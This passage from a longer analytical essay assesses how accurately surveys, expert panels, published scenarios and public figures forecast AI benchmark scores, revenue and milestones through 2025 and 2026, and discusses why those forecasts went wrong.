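| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
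| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Some benchmark forecasts were too high and others too low. Measured in log-odds, respondents expected about half of the actual progress on Cybench and about three-quarters on OSWorld. Epoch AI judged the OSWorld forecast fairly close, but that was before it corrected the best known score from 66.3%.

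The median FrontierMath forecast was very close to the result, but it combines answers given before and after OpenAI announced its o3 model. That model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the best SWE-bench score to 71.7%. Anyone who answered after the announcement had to foresee a rise from 24% to 40%, which is much easier than foreseeing a rise from 2%.

Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of its own models' dangers. They gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would go from low to medium, a 65% chance of the same for a model's ability to act on its own, and a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would go from medium to high. OpenAI raised all three. The median forecasts have an average Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that a forecaster would get by saying 50% each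 time, though three questions are far too few to measure skill. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, before the year ended.

Respondents reasoned that a model would struggle to invent a new weapons threat. But OpenAI's definition also covered enabling someone with basic training to produce a known one, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.2 met that part. Respondents also expected companies to avoid publishing results that made their models look dangerous, so they gave lower forecasts for both weapons and Cybench.

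The survey's respondents expected faster progress than almost anyone else, yet they predicted only about half of the actual revenue. They overestimated public concern, which barely changed. Some had expected job losses or safety worries to draw public attention during the year. Epoch AI suspects that many others simply picked a round number such as 1% or 2%.

### LEAP, the expert panel

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a series of monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and the public (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had 277 experts, of whom 63 were computer scientists, 57 came from industry, and 157 were economists or worked at policy think tanks. It also included 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

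Some of LEAP's forecasts for the end of 2026 were out of date well before then. The table combines the institute's results with those that Todd, a writer who sat on the panel, collected in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

| Question | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | below 32%, for most panellists | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
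| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems | 14% (experts) | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Longest 80% time horizon | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 hours (superforecasters), 3 hours (public) | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The FrontierMath forecast is the most striking. In 2025, most panellists predicted a lower score for the end of 2026 than the AI Digest's respondents had correctly predicted for the end of 2025. Models had reached 24% before the panel existed, so a forecast below 32% allowed for very little further progress.

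The median expert did not expect a score of 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro until the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached that score shortly after the survey closed, and Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%. As a reader of the institute's post pointed out, GPT-5.2's score came from solving five of only 15 problems. Earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems between them. A model with a true success rate of 20% would solve five or more of 15 about one time in six. However, the forecast is judged against the best recorded score, so the 2026 forecast was too low even if GPT-5.2's result was lucky.

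The panel's expectations differed most clearly from the trend in the time-horizon forecast. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The longest 80% horizon at the start was 1.5 hours, and the experts forecast 3.4 hours by the end of December, which implies a doubling time of about seven months. That matches METR's long-run rate since 2019, but horizons had been doubling about every four months since 2024, and at that rate the horizon would exceed six hours by the end of December. Before the survey closed, METR published a horizon for Claude Mythos Preview that was already above the public's median forecast and within half an hour of the other two groups' medians.

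The experts' answers are consistent only if progress slows sharply after 2026. The median expert gave an even chance that a model would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030. If the horizon is 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, it would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027 even if it doubled only every seven months. Reaching eight hours only in 2030 would mean a doubling time of more than two years.

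LEAP also asked experts for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics with a million-dollar prize for each. The experts put the chance at 60% by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that settles one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Unlike the FrontierMath forecast, this one wasn't refuted, because a 60% chance by 2040 easily allows for an early success.

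Expectations differed by group. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, reports that the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of LEAP's forecasts. In late 2025, superforecasters also tended to expect less than experts when the two groups disagreed. But by spring 2026, superforecasters' median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2028, two years before the experts', and they had raised their estimate of AI's effect on society by 2040 about twice as much as the experts had.

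### The dispute over how superforecasters were reported

In LEAP's fifth wave, the institute asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, its own test of forecasting. The median superforecaster answered 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. In its February 2026 summary, the institute called superforecasters the most bullish group on this question.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the summary left out a passage of the full report in which panellists explained why an early win for AI might mean little. They cited the age of the 2024 human scores and the number of questions that reward access to data more than judgment. They also noted that the institute tests many AI systems every two weeks, so one could eventually pass by luck. If 50 entries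 each had an independent 2% chance of passing by luck, at least one would pass about 64% of the time.

A superforecaster who believed all this could predict an early date and still think little of the achievement, so "bullish" is a poor description. But the institute had printed these reservations in its full report, as Good Judgment acknowledges, so the complaint is mainly about emphasis. The institute has also acknowledged that its human scores are old.

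The institute found in July 2026 that AI had probably reached parity, but this doesn't settle LEAP's question, because parity is easier to reach than a win. The institute's straight-line projection of parity in November 2026 still looks more useful now than the panel's dates.

The institute did correct a different reporting error. LEAP had asked panellists what share of the panel would later say that a given scenario of AI progress had happened, and the institute reported the answers as the probability of the scenario. The two can differ widely. A panellist who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a quarter of colleagues to call it rapid, would answer 25% for rapid progress while giving it no chance. After a blogger known as titotal explained the problem, the institute revised both its report and the post that announced the panel, according to the updates to Forecasting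 Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

### The AI Impacts surveys

The longest series of predictions comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has four times surveyed researchers who published at leading AI conferences. Katja Grace, who started the series, asked when there would be a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. She also asked some respondents, in almost the same words, when every occupation could be fully automated.

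| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

(The 2023 figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the 2024 ones from Portfolio.)

Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that do every task better should be able to fill every occupation. The forecast dates for these two milestones should therefore be close together, but they are at least 56 years apart in every survey. One possible reason is that the question about occupations followed several questions about particular jobs, which may have brought specific obstacles to mind. The researchers who ran the latest survey don't know why the difference is so large.

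Wording also affected forecasts of nearer milestones. In a 2016 example from Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*, researchers who were asked when AI would have a 50% chance of managing a certain image task said 2020. When the question was how likely AI was to manage it by 2026, the answer was also 50%. The two answers are consistent only if the researchers expected no progress for six years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes further choices that analysts have to make. Each respondent supplies only three pairs of years and probabilities, so the analyst has to fit a curve to each respondent's answers and then decide how to combine the curves.

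### Too early in 2016, too late in 2022

Alexander graded the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey about seven years later. Of those he could judge, the surveyed researchers were too early on six and too late on six, and only one outcome fell outside their 90% interval. They expected AI to beat the best StarCraft players by 2020 and to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, but neither had happened. They expected AI to take until 2026 to write simple sorting programs in Python, but it did so in 2021. They correctly predicted that AI would write a good high-school history essay in 2023. Overall, progress was slower than they expected in games and robotics and faster in language.

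The 2022 survey used the same questions, and the predictions were much worse. AI achieved nine of the milestones earlier than the researchers expected and none later, and eight of the nine fell outside the 90% interval. Some had already happened when the survey went out. For example, a program had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the median answer for that milestone was 2027. Respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about something already done, but that can't explain their errors on the five milestones that ChatGPT achieved about three months after the survey, which they had expected to take between four and ten years.

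Alexander's explanation is that people without a worked-out view convert how hard something feels into a number of years. They always place something that seems fairly hard five or ten years away, whatever the current date. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical predicted date shifted three years later, halfway between keeping the same date and keeping the same number of years away. For the history essay, it moved from 2023 to 2025. On this account, the researchers' usual intervals matched the pace of progress in 2016 by chance rather than through special insight, and stopped matching when the pace changed.

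We can't determine from the surveys whether this is the full explanation, because only about 6% of the 2022 respondents had also answered in 2016. But both samples came from the same conferences, and it is hard to believe that researchers became so much worse informed about their own field in six years.

The distant forecasts for mathematics fit the same explanation. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that researchers in 2023 thought AI would need 27 years, until about 2050, to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd reports that the median in December 2024 was about 2054. In one year the date had become roughly four years later, even though the date for machines doing every task had become five years earlier.

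OpenAI's computer-checked Navier–Stokes proof came 21 months after that survey, about 28 years before the median date. A median is the year by which the chance reaches 50%, so researchers could still have expected a small chance of success by 2026, and how surprising the proof is depends on how small that chance was. Their answers were also inconsistent, because the same group gave 2042 as the date for machines that outperform people at every task, and it is hard to see why such machines would need another 12 years to do something human mathematicians have done.

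### Why forecasts were accurate for 2025 and too low again for 2026

A change in who answered explains much of the apparent pattern in these results, in which forecasters badly underestimated AI in 2021 and 2022, learned to predict benchmarks by 2025, and then underestimated AI again. The AI Digest's respondents were volunteers who followed AI closely and expected it to transform the world soon. LEAP's experts were a broader group, and most of them didn't work on AI systems. The two groups forecast FrontierMath results less than a year apart, and LEAP's forecasts were far lower. If the institute had asked its panel the AI Digest's questions, the forecasts for 2025 might also have been too low.

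Progress also sped up. METR's time horizons doubled roughly every seven months until about 2024, and a forecaster in early 2025 had little evidence that the faster pace would last. Todd says this is why many of his own forecasts fell halfway between the old and new rates. That compromise was sensible under uncertainty but became an error as evidence for the faster rate built up. LEAP's panellists were still forecasting at the old rate in April 2026.

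#### Neglected trends

The evidence that forecasters pay too little attention to trends is fairly strong. In the Persuasion Tournament, extending the trend did better than individual judgment. Epoch AI found that several of the few dozen AI Digest respondents who explained their Cybench forecasts hadn't extended past scores and had argued only that the tasks were hard. LEAP's horizon forecast makes a subtler version of the same mistake by following a trend that had already ended. But Steinhardt's contest shows the risk of relying on trends alone, since the early data on MATH wrongly pointed to slow progress.

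#### Out-of-date starting points

An outdated baseline accounts for roughly half of the shortfall, in proportional terms, in the median forecast for the AI Digest survey's revenue question. The survey gave current revenue as $4.7 billion, but OpenAI's part of that figure dated from August 2024, and by December the true total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the survey's figure. The same growth from the correct baseline would have given about $21.8 billion. The other half of the shortfall arose because revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year, rather than 3.4-fold. Epoch AI gives the old baseline a little less weight. Many of the written explanations assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, which would have produced at most $19.2 billion even from the correct baseline.

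Forecasts can be too high even when they start from an outdated baseline. Some respondents started from 55% on SWE-bench Verified when o3 had already reached 71.7%, yet the median forecast was too high.

#### Caution about new methods

Reasoning models were new when the AI Digest ran its survey, and forecasters who expected much from them gave higher numbers. The higher forecasts were right for RE-Bench but wrong for SWE-bench Verified, where several people argued that coding tasks suited such models especially well. In mathematics, caution seems to have caused more error. Todd had assumed that coming up with original ideas would be much harder for models than solving difficult problems with known answers, and he thinks this made him too pessimistic about open problems. Many mathematicians would have called that assumption reasonable in 2025.

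#### Deference within groups

In the Persuasion Tournament, experts and superforecasters both predicted that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost about $100 million to $180 million. GPT-4's training compute had already cost roughly $50 million, so the predictions implied a two- to fourfold increase in about eight years. Experts had started with much higher estimates and lowered them after discussion with superforecasters, who raised theirs only slightly. A reader of Cotra and Piper's essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence took this as a sign of groupthink, and suggested that superforecasters learn to defer to one another because other superforecasters are usually right.

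This is only one question, and the experts may have changed their minds because the arguments persuaded them, as the tournament intended. The overall results are evidence against a general habit of deference, because taking the median of many forecasts greatly improved accuracy, which happens only when people make different mistakes. Deference probably explains the forecast of training costs better than it explains the low forecasts for benchmarks.

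The errors on revenue and public concern need a separate explanation because they went in opposite directions. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters had less good data to extrapolate from than they had for benchmarks. On public concern, they may also have assumed that other people would soon notice what they found important. Someone who thinks about AI every day may easily overestimate how many Americans will name it in a poll when they could name the economy, immigration or anything else.

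### Small samples and mixed questions

All of this evidence comes from a small number of questions. Steinhardt's contest had two relevant benchmarks, the tournament had four scored AI outcomes, and the AI Digest asked about five. Mathematics tests appear in all three, and SWE-bench Verified, RE-Bench and Cybench all depend on coding skill, so the results aren't independent. Having thousands of respondents gives a precise measure of what they think, but even 2,000 forecasts of the same benchmark can be compared with only one outcome.

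The samples are also unrepresentative, which could bias the answers in either direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists optimism as a likely bias in expert surveys, because people who choose to work on AI may think well of its prospects. But AI Impacts sent its latest survey to 19,874 addresses, and about 10% replied. AI Impacts thinks staff at the leading AI companies were under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences used to find respondents. These staff are the most likely to know about unreleased models, so having too few of them could help explain why the forecasts for mathematics were so late, although nobody has tested whether their answers would have been better.

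Skill at answering short-term questions is also an uncertain guide to skill at answering distant ones. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the 38 scored questions and their views about risks to humanity by 2100. The AI Digest respondents who expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030 were about as accurate on the 2025 questions as those who expected it later.

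The claim that tools would add to the gains from better models is hard to test, mainly because hardly any forecasting question separates the two. When the AI Digest's survey opened, Amazon's Q Developer Agent, a complete product with its own scaffold, had the best score on SWE-bench Verified. Three weeks later, a new model, o3, beat it. A forecaster who predicted 88% might have expected better models, better scaffolds or both, and we can't tell from the score of 80.9% which expectation was wrong. LEAP's time-horizon question has the same problem, since METR changes the model with every release and sometimes changes the scaffold too.

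An organiser could separate gains from better software from gains from better models by asking forecasters two questions: how a named model already on sale will score in a year with the best software built for it by then, and how the best new model at that time will score with today's software. Neither the contests nor the surveys have included such a pair of questions.

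## Scored scenarios and individual predictions

Contest questions rarely distinguish gains due to tools from gains due to better models, but some people have published forecasts that explain how they expected progress to happen. Two of these, from 2021 and 2024, cover tools at length, and both are now old enough to grade at least in part.

### Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario

In August 2021, over a year before ChatGPT, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a story of AI progress with a section for each year from 2022 to 2026. In an interview with Asterisk, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), he explained his reasoning. He expected that once models could write good text, developers would train them to write notes to themselves before answering and to search the web. He expected "bureaucracies" to follow, in which copies of a model call on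 one another and review each other's work. Researchers now call these ideas chain of thought, tool use and scaffolding. In the section for 2025, bigger models have gone out of fashion, and "What's cool is making them run longer in bureaucracies of various designs".

That was a good forecast. Reasoning models and agents were among the main advances of 2025, and both use more compute on each task. But running models longer mattered more than organizing them into a bureaucracy. In METR's tests of coding agents, elaborate scaffolds did little better than a simple loop, and much of the improvement since 2024 has come from training single models to reason at length.

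The section for 2024 is right that bureaucracies would do impressive things but remain unreliable at most tasks. It wrongly predicts that long streams of notes would drift off topic and end in gibberish. Auto-GPT had behaved a little like that in 2023, but o1, the first reasoning model, was making good use of such notes before the end of 2024.

Kokotajlo's clearest mistake about agents was about how companies would build them. He expected companies to train language models on games such as Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, and assistants to play video games with their users. Companies instead used maths, coding and web-research problems. He told Asterisk that he should have worked out the costs, since a video game's images take many tokens and playing with users would earn little extra revenue.

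*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) split the first three years of the story into 35 predictions and graded each one.

| Grade | Section for 2022 | Section for 2023 | Section for 2024 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Partly right or unclear | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Predictions graded | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

(The evaluation's own totals are 8 partly right and 6 wrong, because of a slip in the addition.)

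The share of items that were entirely right fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, as one would expect when each year of the story builds on the last. The grader spent about an hour, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, who was working with Kokotajlo. Some items were easy to get right, such as the statement that in 2022 "the hype is building".

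Even a careful grader has a lot of discretion. In Kokotajlo's story, no substantially bigger models appear in 2024. The evaluation lists this among his most impressive predictions, but his interviewer at Asterisk counted it as a miss because companies did train some bigger models that year.

Beyond the technology itself, Kokotajlo wrongly expected new factories to ease the chip shortage in 2024. He also expected AI propaganda to help split liberals and conservatives into separate online worlds, a prediction he says he basically missed. He underestimated how many people would use chatbots, predicting hundreds of millions of regular users in 2026. By his account, there are billions.

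### Aschenbrenner's remote workers

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay that predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most mental work as well as people, by 2027. Part of his argument concerned "unhobbling", his word for removing simple limits that stop models from using abilities they already have. The models of 2024 could work on a problem only briefly, couldn't use a computer properly and lacked information about a user's company. He argued that without those limits, they would become agents that companies could take on like remote workers.

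Developers have since given reasoning models far more time to think and improved models' computer use, with the best OSWorld score tripling during 2025. But longer thinking required a new kind of training as well as better software, so its success is stronger evidence for gains from post-training enhancements in general than for gains from tools.

The predicted AI remote worker doesn't exist yet, though the forecast has a year left to run. In August 2026 Cotra judged that AI was very far from organising a 100-guest wedding on its own. She expected agents' unreliability and poor judgment to cause real trouble in a project of that size, and a remote worker would need to be reliable and have good judgment.

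Graders disagree about Aschenbrenner's worst error. *How did Leopold do* (Harris, 2026) names his revenue forecast. He had predicted $100 billion a year by mid-2026, and the best figure in March was $60 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion by July, so the verdict depends partly on whether the forecast was for one company or several. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) names his prediction that open-source models would fade. It graded eight major predictions and found three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to judge.

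### How AI 2027's authors graded it

In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025, AI automates coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent, far better than the best people at every mental task, by the end of that year. The authors wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, Lifland said in the podcast interview *50 – Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), but they didn't consider every detail likely. They all thought 2027 was the most likely year for this takeoff, or close to it, but Kokotajlo's median had already moved later by the time they published. Progress could therefore be slower than in the scenario without being slower than the authors expected.

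In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the predictions for 2025. They gave each measurable item a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. In effect:

pace = time the scenario took to reach a level ÷ time reality took

OpenAI's valuation is a simple example. It was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The scenario's leading company reaches $500 billion in two months, by June, but OpenAI took six months, until October. That is a pace of 2/6, or about 0.33. The authors calculated 0.44, so they must have treated the dates or the values between funding rounds a little differently.

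| Item | *AI 2027* | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Lead of the top company over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The overall pace was about 65%. AI Futures Project also judged most of the story's descriptions of 2025 to be on schedule, including those about tools. In the story, personal assistants that can order a meal struggle to attract users, while coding agents start to change programmers' work but remain unreliable. The group thought all of this was broadly accurate, except that people gave agents fewer instructions through workplace chat programs than the story suggests.

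The authors converted the pace into dates by lengthening the story's timeline in proportion. In the story, the takeoff begins about 21 months after publication and ends after about 33. At 65% of that speed, it would begin after about 32 months and end after about 51, so it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The calculation assumes that the pace measured in 2025 will hold for the rest of the story.

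Several choices affect the 65%:

- **Averaging.** The authors averaged within categories such as compute and revenue before combining them, which gave 58% to 66%. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Seven of the 15 concern compute, which the authors didn't want to dominate the result.
- **The time-horizon curve.** The authors took the runs of their forecasting model in which AI becomes a superhuman coder in March 2027, as in the scenario, and picked a central one. METR's 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of that run, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on their published graph, which contained an error.
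- **The starting point for research speed.** The pace for AI's contribution to the speed of AI research was only 17%. In an exchange on the blog Second Thoughts, Kokotajlo explained that this was mainly because he and his colleagues had lowered their estimate for early 2025. He thought the rate of improvement had been close to what they expected.

The result for the benchmark item also depends on which score the grader uses. The best score on SWE-bench Verified started at 72%, and by mid-2025 it had risen only 19% as much as predicted. But *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) used Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 82%, from late September, and called the forecast remarkably close. That score was 77% of the way from the starting point to the prediction, and it came about a month late. Anthropic got the 82% by running several attempts at each task and selecting one, which is a post-training enhancement.

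The lower score is the better test because it was the best plain result by the forecast's deadline. The forecast was too high even for the end of the year, when the best score in Epoch AI's count was 80.9%. The AI Digest's respondents made a similar mistake.

A July 2026 note from AI Futures Project raised the estimated pace to about 75%, and the project's August update gave a range of 70% to 90%. Part of the increase is real. Todd points out that the scenario's leading company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. But the August update also dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the SWE-bench miss, and the late-2025 compute predictions. That is reasonable for estimating the current position, but it means the increase from 65% to 75% doesn't by itself show that progress sped up.

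The authors said their biggest error was predicting that public concern about AI would grow, since a survey showed no increase. They also found no sign that China had merged its AI projects, which it does by mid-2026 in the story. They were right that coding automation would be the main development early in the year.

None of these grades tests the scenario's most controversial claim, that automated research will produce superintelligence within about a year. A reader on Second Thoughts described *AI 2027* as two stories, one of ordinary progress until early 2027 and one of a huge leap. The accuracy of the first story is only weak evidence for the second, because many people who doubt the leap would also have predicted steady progress in 2025.

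### Cotra's scorecards

Cotra has no scored predictions from 2023. She recalls underestimating benchmark performance and overestimating practical usefulness in earlier years, but says it is hard to be sure because she didn't register clear forecasts.

Alexander graded Cotra's earlier model of when transformative AI would arrive, in a passage that a reader quoted under AI Futures Project's February grading. Cotra came close on how much companies would spend and how much computing the money would buy. This supports her main reason for expecting surprises in 2023, which was that experts were underestimating spending. But she assumed that better algorithms would raise efficiency by 30% a year, and Alexander puts the actual figure at 200%. Over five years, 30% a year multiplies efficiency by 3.7, while 200% a year multiplies it by 243.

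She answered the AI Digest survey for 2025 on 13 December 2024. According to Planned Obsolescence, she was too optimistic about almost every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, where o3 raised the best score about a week after she answered. She predicted about $17 billion in revenue for AI companies, far below the actual $30.5 billion. This pattern was the reverse of the errors she recalls from earlier years. She suspects that the survey's starting figure for revenue was too low, which would explain part of the revenue error.

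For 2026 she chose an easier and a harder task in each of five areas. She gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of managing each harder one. Planned Obsolescence (2026) gives her verdicts as of 13 August.

| Area | 80% task | Verdict | 20% task | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2, a new card game | Not yet |
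| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a 100-guest wedding | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a festival-quality film of over ten minutes | Not yet |
| Making games | Write a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Write an excellent ten-hour text adventure | Not yet |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 Olympiad problem | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

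Cotra concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. The table doesn't clearly show that, because an 80% chance by December already implies a good chance by August. Suppose AI's chance of completing a given task was the same each month until it succeeded. An 80% chance over eleven and a half months is then about a 63% chance over the first seven, and a 20% chance becomes about 13%. Her forecasts would imply about three of the easier tasks done by mid-August and fewer than one of the harder ones, which is roughly what she found.

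Mathematics is the exception. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs or counterexamples. Cotra calls the journal prediction ambiguous because an agent may still be unable to explain its results well enough to write the paper, but she thinks AI has exceeded the prediction in spirit.

Two features of the exercise favour AI. Cotra picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI. She also delegated much of the scoring to two AI models, Fable and Sol, though she didn't simply accept their answers. For the birthday party, Fable's answer was that an AI had probably organised one already without anyone documenting it, but Cotra sided with Sol's more cautious answer.

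### Todd's scorecard

Todd's record leans more clearly towards underestimation. In March 2025 he argued that larger training runs, reinforcement learning, more computing per answer, and agent scaffolding would all keep producing progress until 2028, and so far they have. He is especially proud of calling agents "the next stage of scaling". He also expected most of the economy to carry on as normal, and AI has had no large effect on output or employment.

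His numerical forecasts were less accurate. By his own count, three or four of the article's informal figures for the end of 2026 were too low and about three were on track. He also scored five of his formal forecasts from the LEAP panel. Three outcomes fell within his intervals, and his other two forecasts were far too low. He forecast that models would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, but they reached 53% a year early. He did better than most of the panel on time horizons, forecasting six hours at 80% reliability, which still looked on track in October. Only his revenue forecast, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may prove too high.

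Todd also gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics by December 2027. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came 15 months before that deadline, which gives him a Brier score of 0.86. The AI researcher Aidan McLau had made the opposite error in 2024, when he gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, which gives him a better score of 0.36. The two forecasts cover different periods, but the scores show that underestimating progress can be penalized as heavily as overestimating it.

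### Probabilities and intervals

In 2021 and 2022 the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who disagreed about whether AI would improve smoothly or in sudden jumps, looked for a question on which their forecasts differed and settled on whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Models reached gold in July 2025, though none solved the sixth problem, which is usually the hardest. A year later, several systems got perfect scores.

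Yudkowsky gave the outcome twice the probability that Christiano did. Someone who had trusted both equally should now put about 67% on Yudkowsky being the better forecaster, which is a modest change. Both thought gold was unlikely, with Brier scores of 0.85 for Christiano and 0.71 for Yudkowsky. Christiano's 8% was almost the same as the AI experts' figure in the Persuasion Tournament. The result is not evidence about tools, because the models that OpenAI and Google entered worked without a code interpreter or web search.

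In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, the machine-learning researcher Nicholas Carlini (2025) found a way to detect overconfidence in a group before the outcomes were known, although a single probability can't show that a person is overconfident. He asked readers of his website for 90% intervals on AI questions, including what share of the other participants the best AI system would beat in a major programming contest by 2027. Whatever the answer turns out to be, at most half of the readers' intervals will contain it, when about nine in ten should if the intervals were sound.

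Readers could have answered 0% to 100% to be certain of being right, but most chose narrow ranges. Carlini found the same overconfidence on every question. This overconfidence doesn't show in which direction readers erred, and he thought people who expected AGI soon were as overconfident as those who dismissed it.

### Company leaders and sceptics

In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". Programmers adopted agents quickly. By September, Claude Code was earning at a rate of over $500 million a year, and its usage had grown more than tenfold in three months. General-purpose assistants had difficulty attracting users. Altman was partly right about adoption, but he didn't say how to measure a change in companies' output, and he said only that these changes might happen.

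Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a more specific forecast in March 2025, saying that within three to six months "AI is writing 90 percent of the code". Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly collection of forecasts, calls this false in the relevant sense. Taylor doesn't accept line counts as a measure, since a model can produce most of the lines while people still decide what to build and check the result. Amodei also didn't say whose code he meant. A grader could perhaps judge the forecast correct by counting lines at one company, but as a statement about software in general, it was wrong by September 2025.

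Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year", a prediction Taylor graded mostly false. Anthropic has made a bolder forecast, still unresolved, that AI systems will match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of this at around 6%.

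Taylor's collection has 12 graded predictions about 2025. Nine expected too much of AI, one expected too little, one was partly right and one was correct. Todd reached almost the opposite conclusion, that nearly everyone had underestimated AI. They looked at different people. Taylor collected notable short-term claims, which tend to come from enthusiasts, while Todd mostly scored surveys, which include many people with moderate views. Todd also had most of 2026 to look back on, when progress in mathematics in particular was very fast.

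Todd says that readers would have done well to interpret company leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months. This is useful advice for readers but a lenient standard for judging the leaders, because a six-month forecast is wrong if the predicted result takes 18 months.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, made the correct prediction in Taylor's collection. He had agreed on a list of hard tasks with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and predicted that "No single system will solve more than 4" of them by the end of 2025. Taylor thought AI could perhaps do one. Marcus's forecast was a good one because it gave a number and a date, so it could have been proved wrong.

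Marcus's prediction about mathematics fared badly. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted that AI would soon produce "world-class mathematicians", probably within a year. According to Todd, Marcus called this "pure fantasy". By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems.

In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025), Carlini writes that from about 2018 to 2021 he thought language models were "fun toys" with "no practical real world utility", and that he was clearly wrong. He also recalls that Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, predicted in the 1970s that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. Carlini suggests that anyone who believes in a fundamental limit should name in advance an achievement that would change their mind. Marcus roughly does this with his list of tasks, and few forecasts from company leaders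 are as easy to check.

### How selection affects the record

Successful bold forecasts get far more attention than failed or cautious ones. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander wrote of Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario that "He got it all right", before listing several misses. Alexander had helped write *AI 2027*. Many people were speculating about AI in 2021, so some were bound to come close. Kokotajlo's success is less likely to be luck because he got many details right and explained the mechanism, but nobody knows how many equally detailed scenarios from that year have been forgotten.

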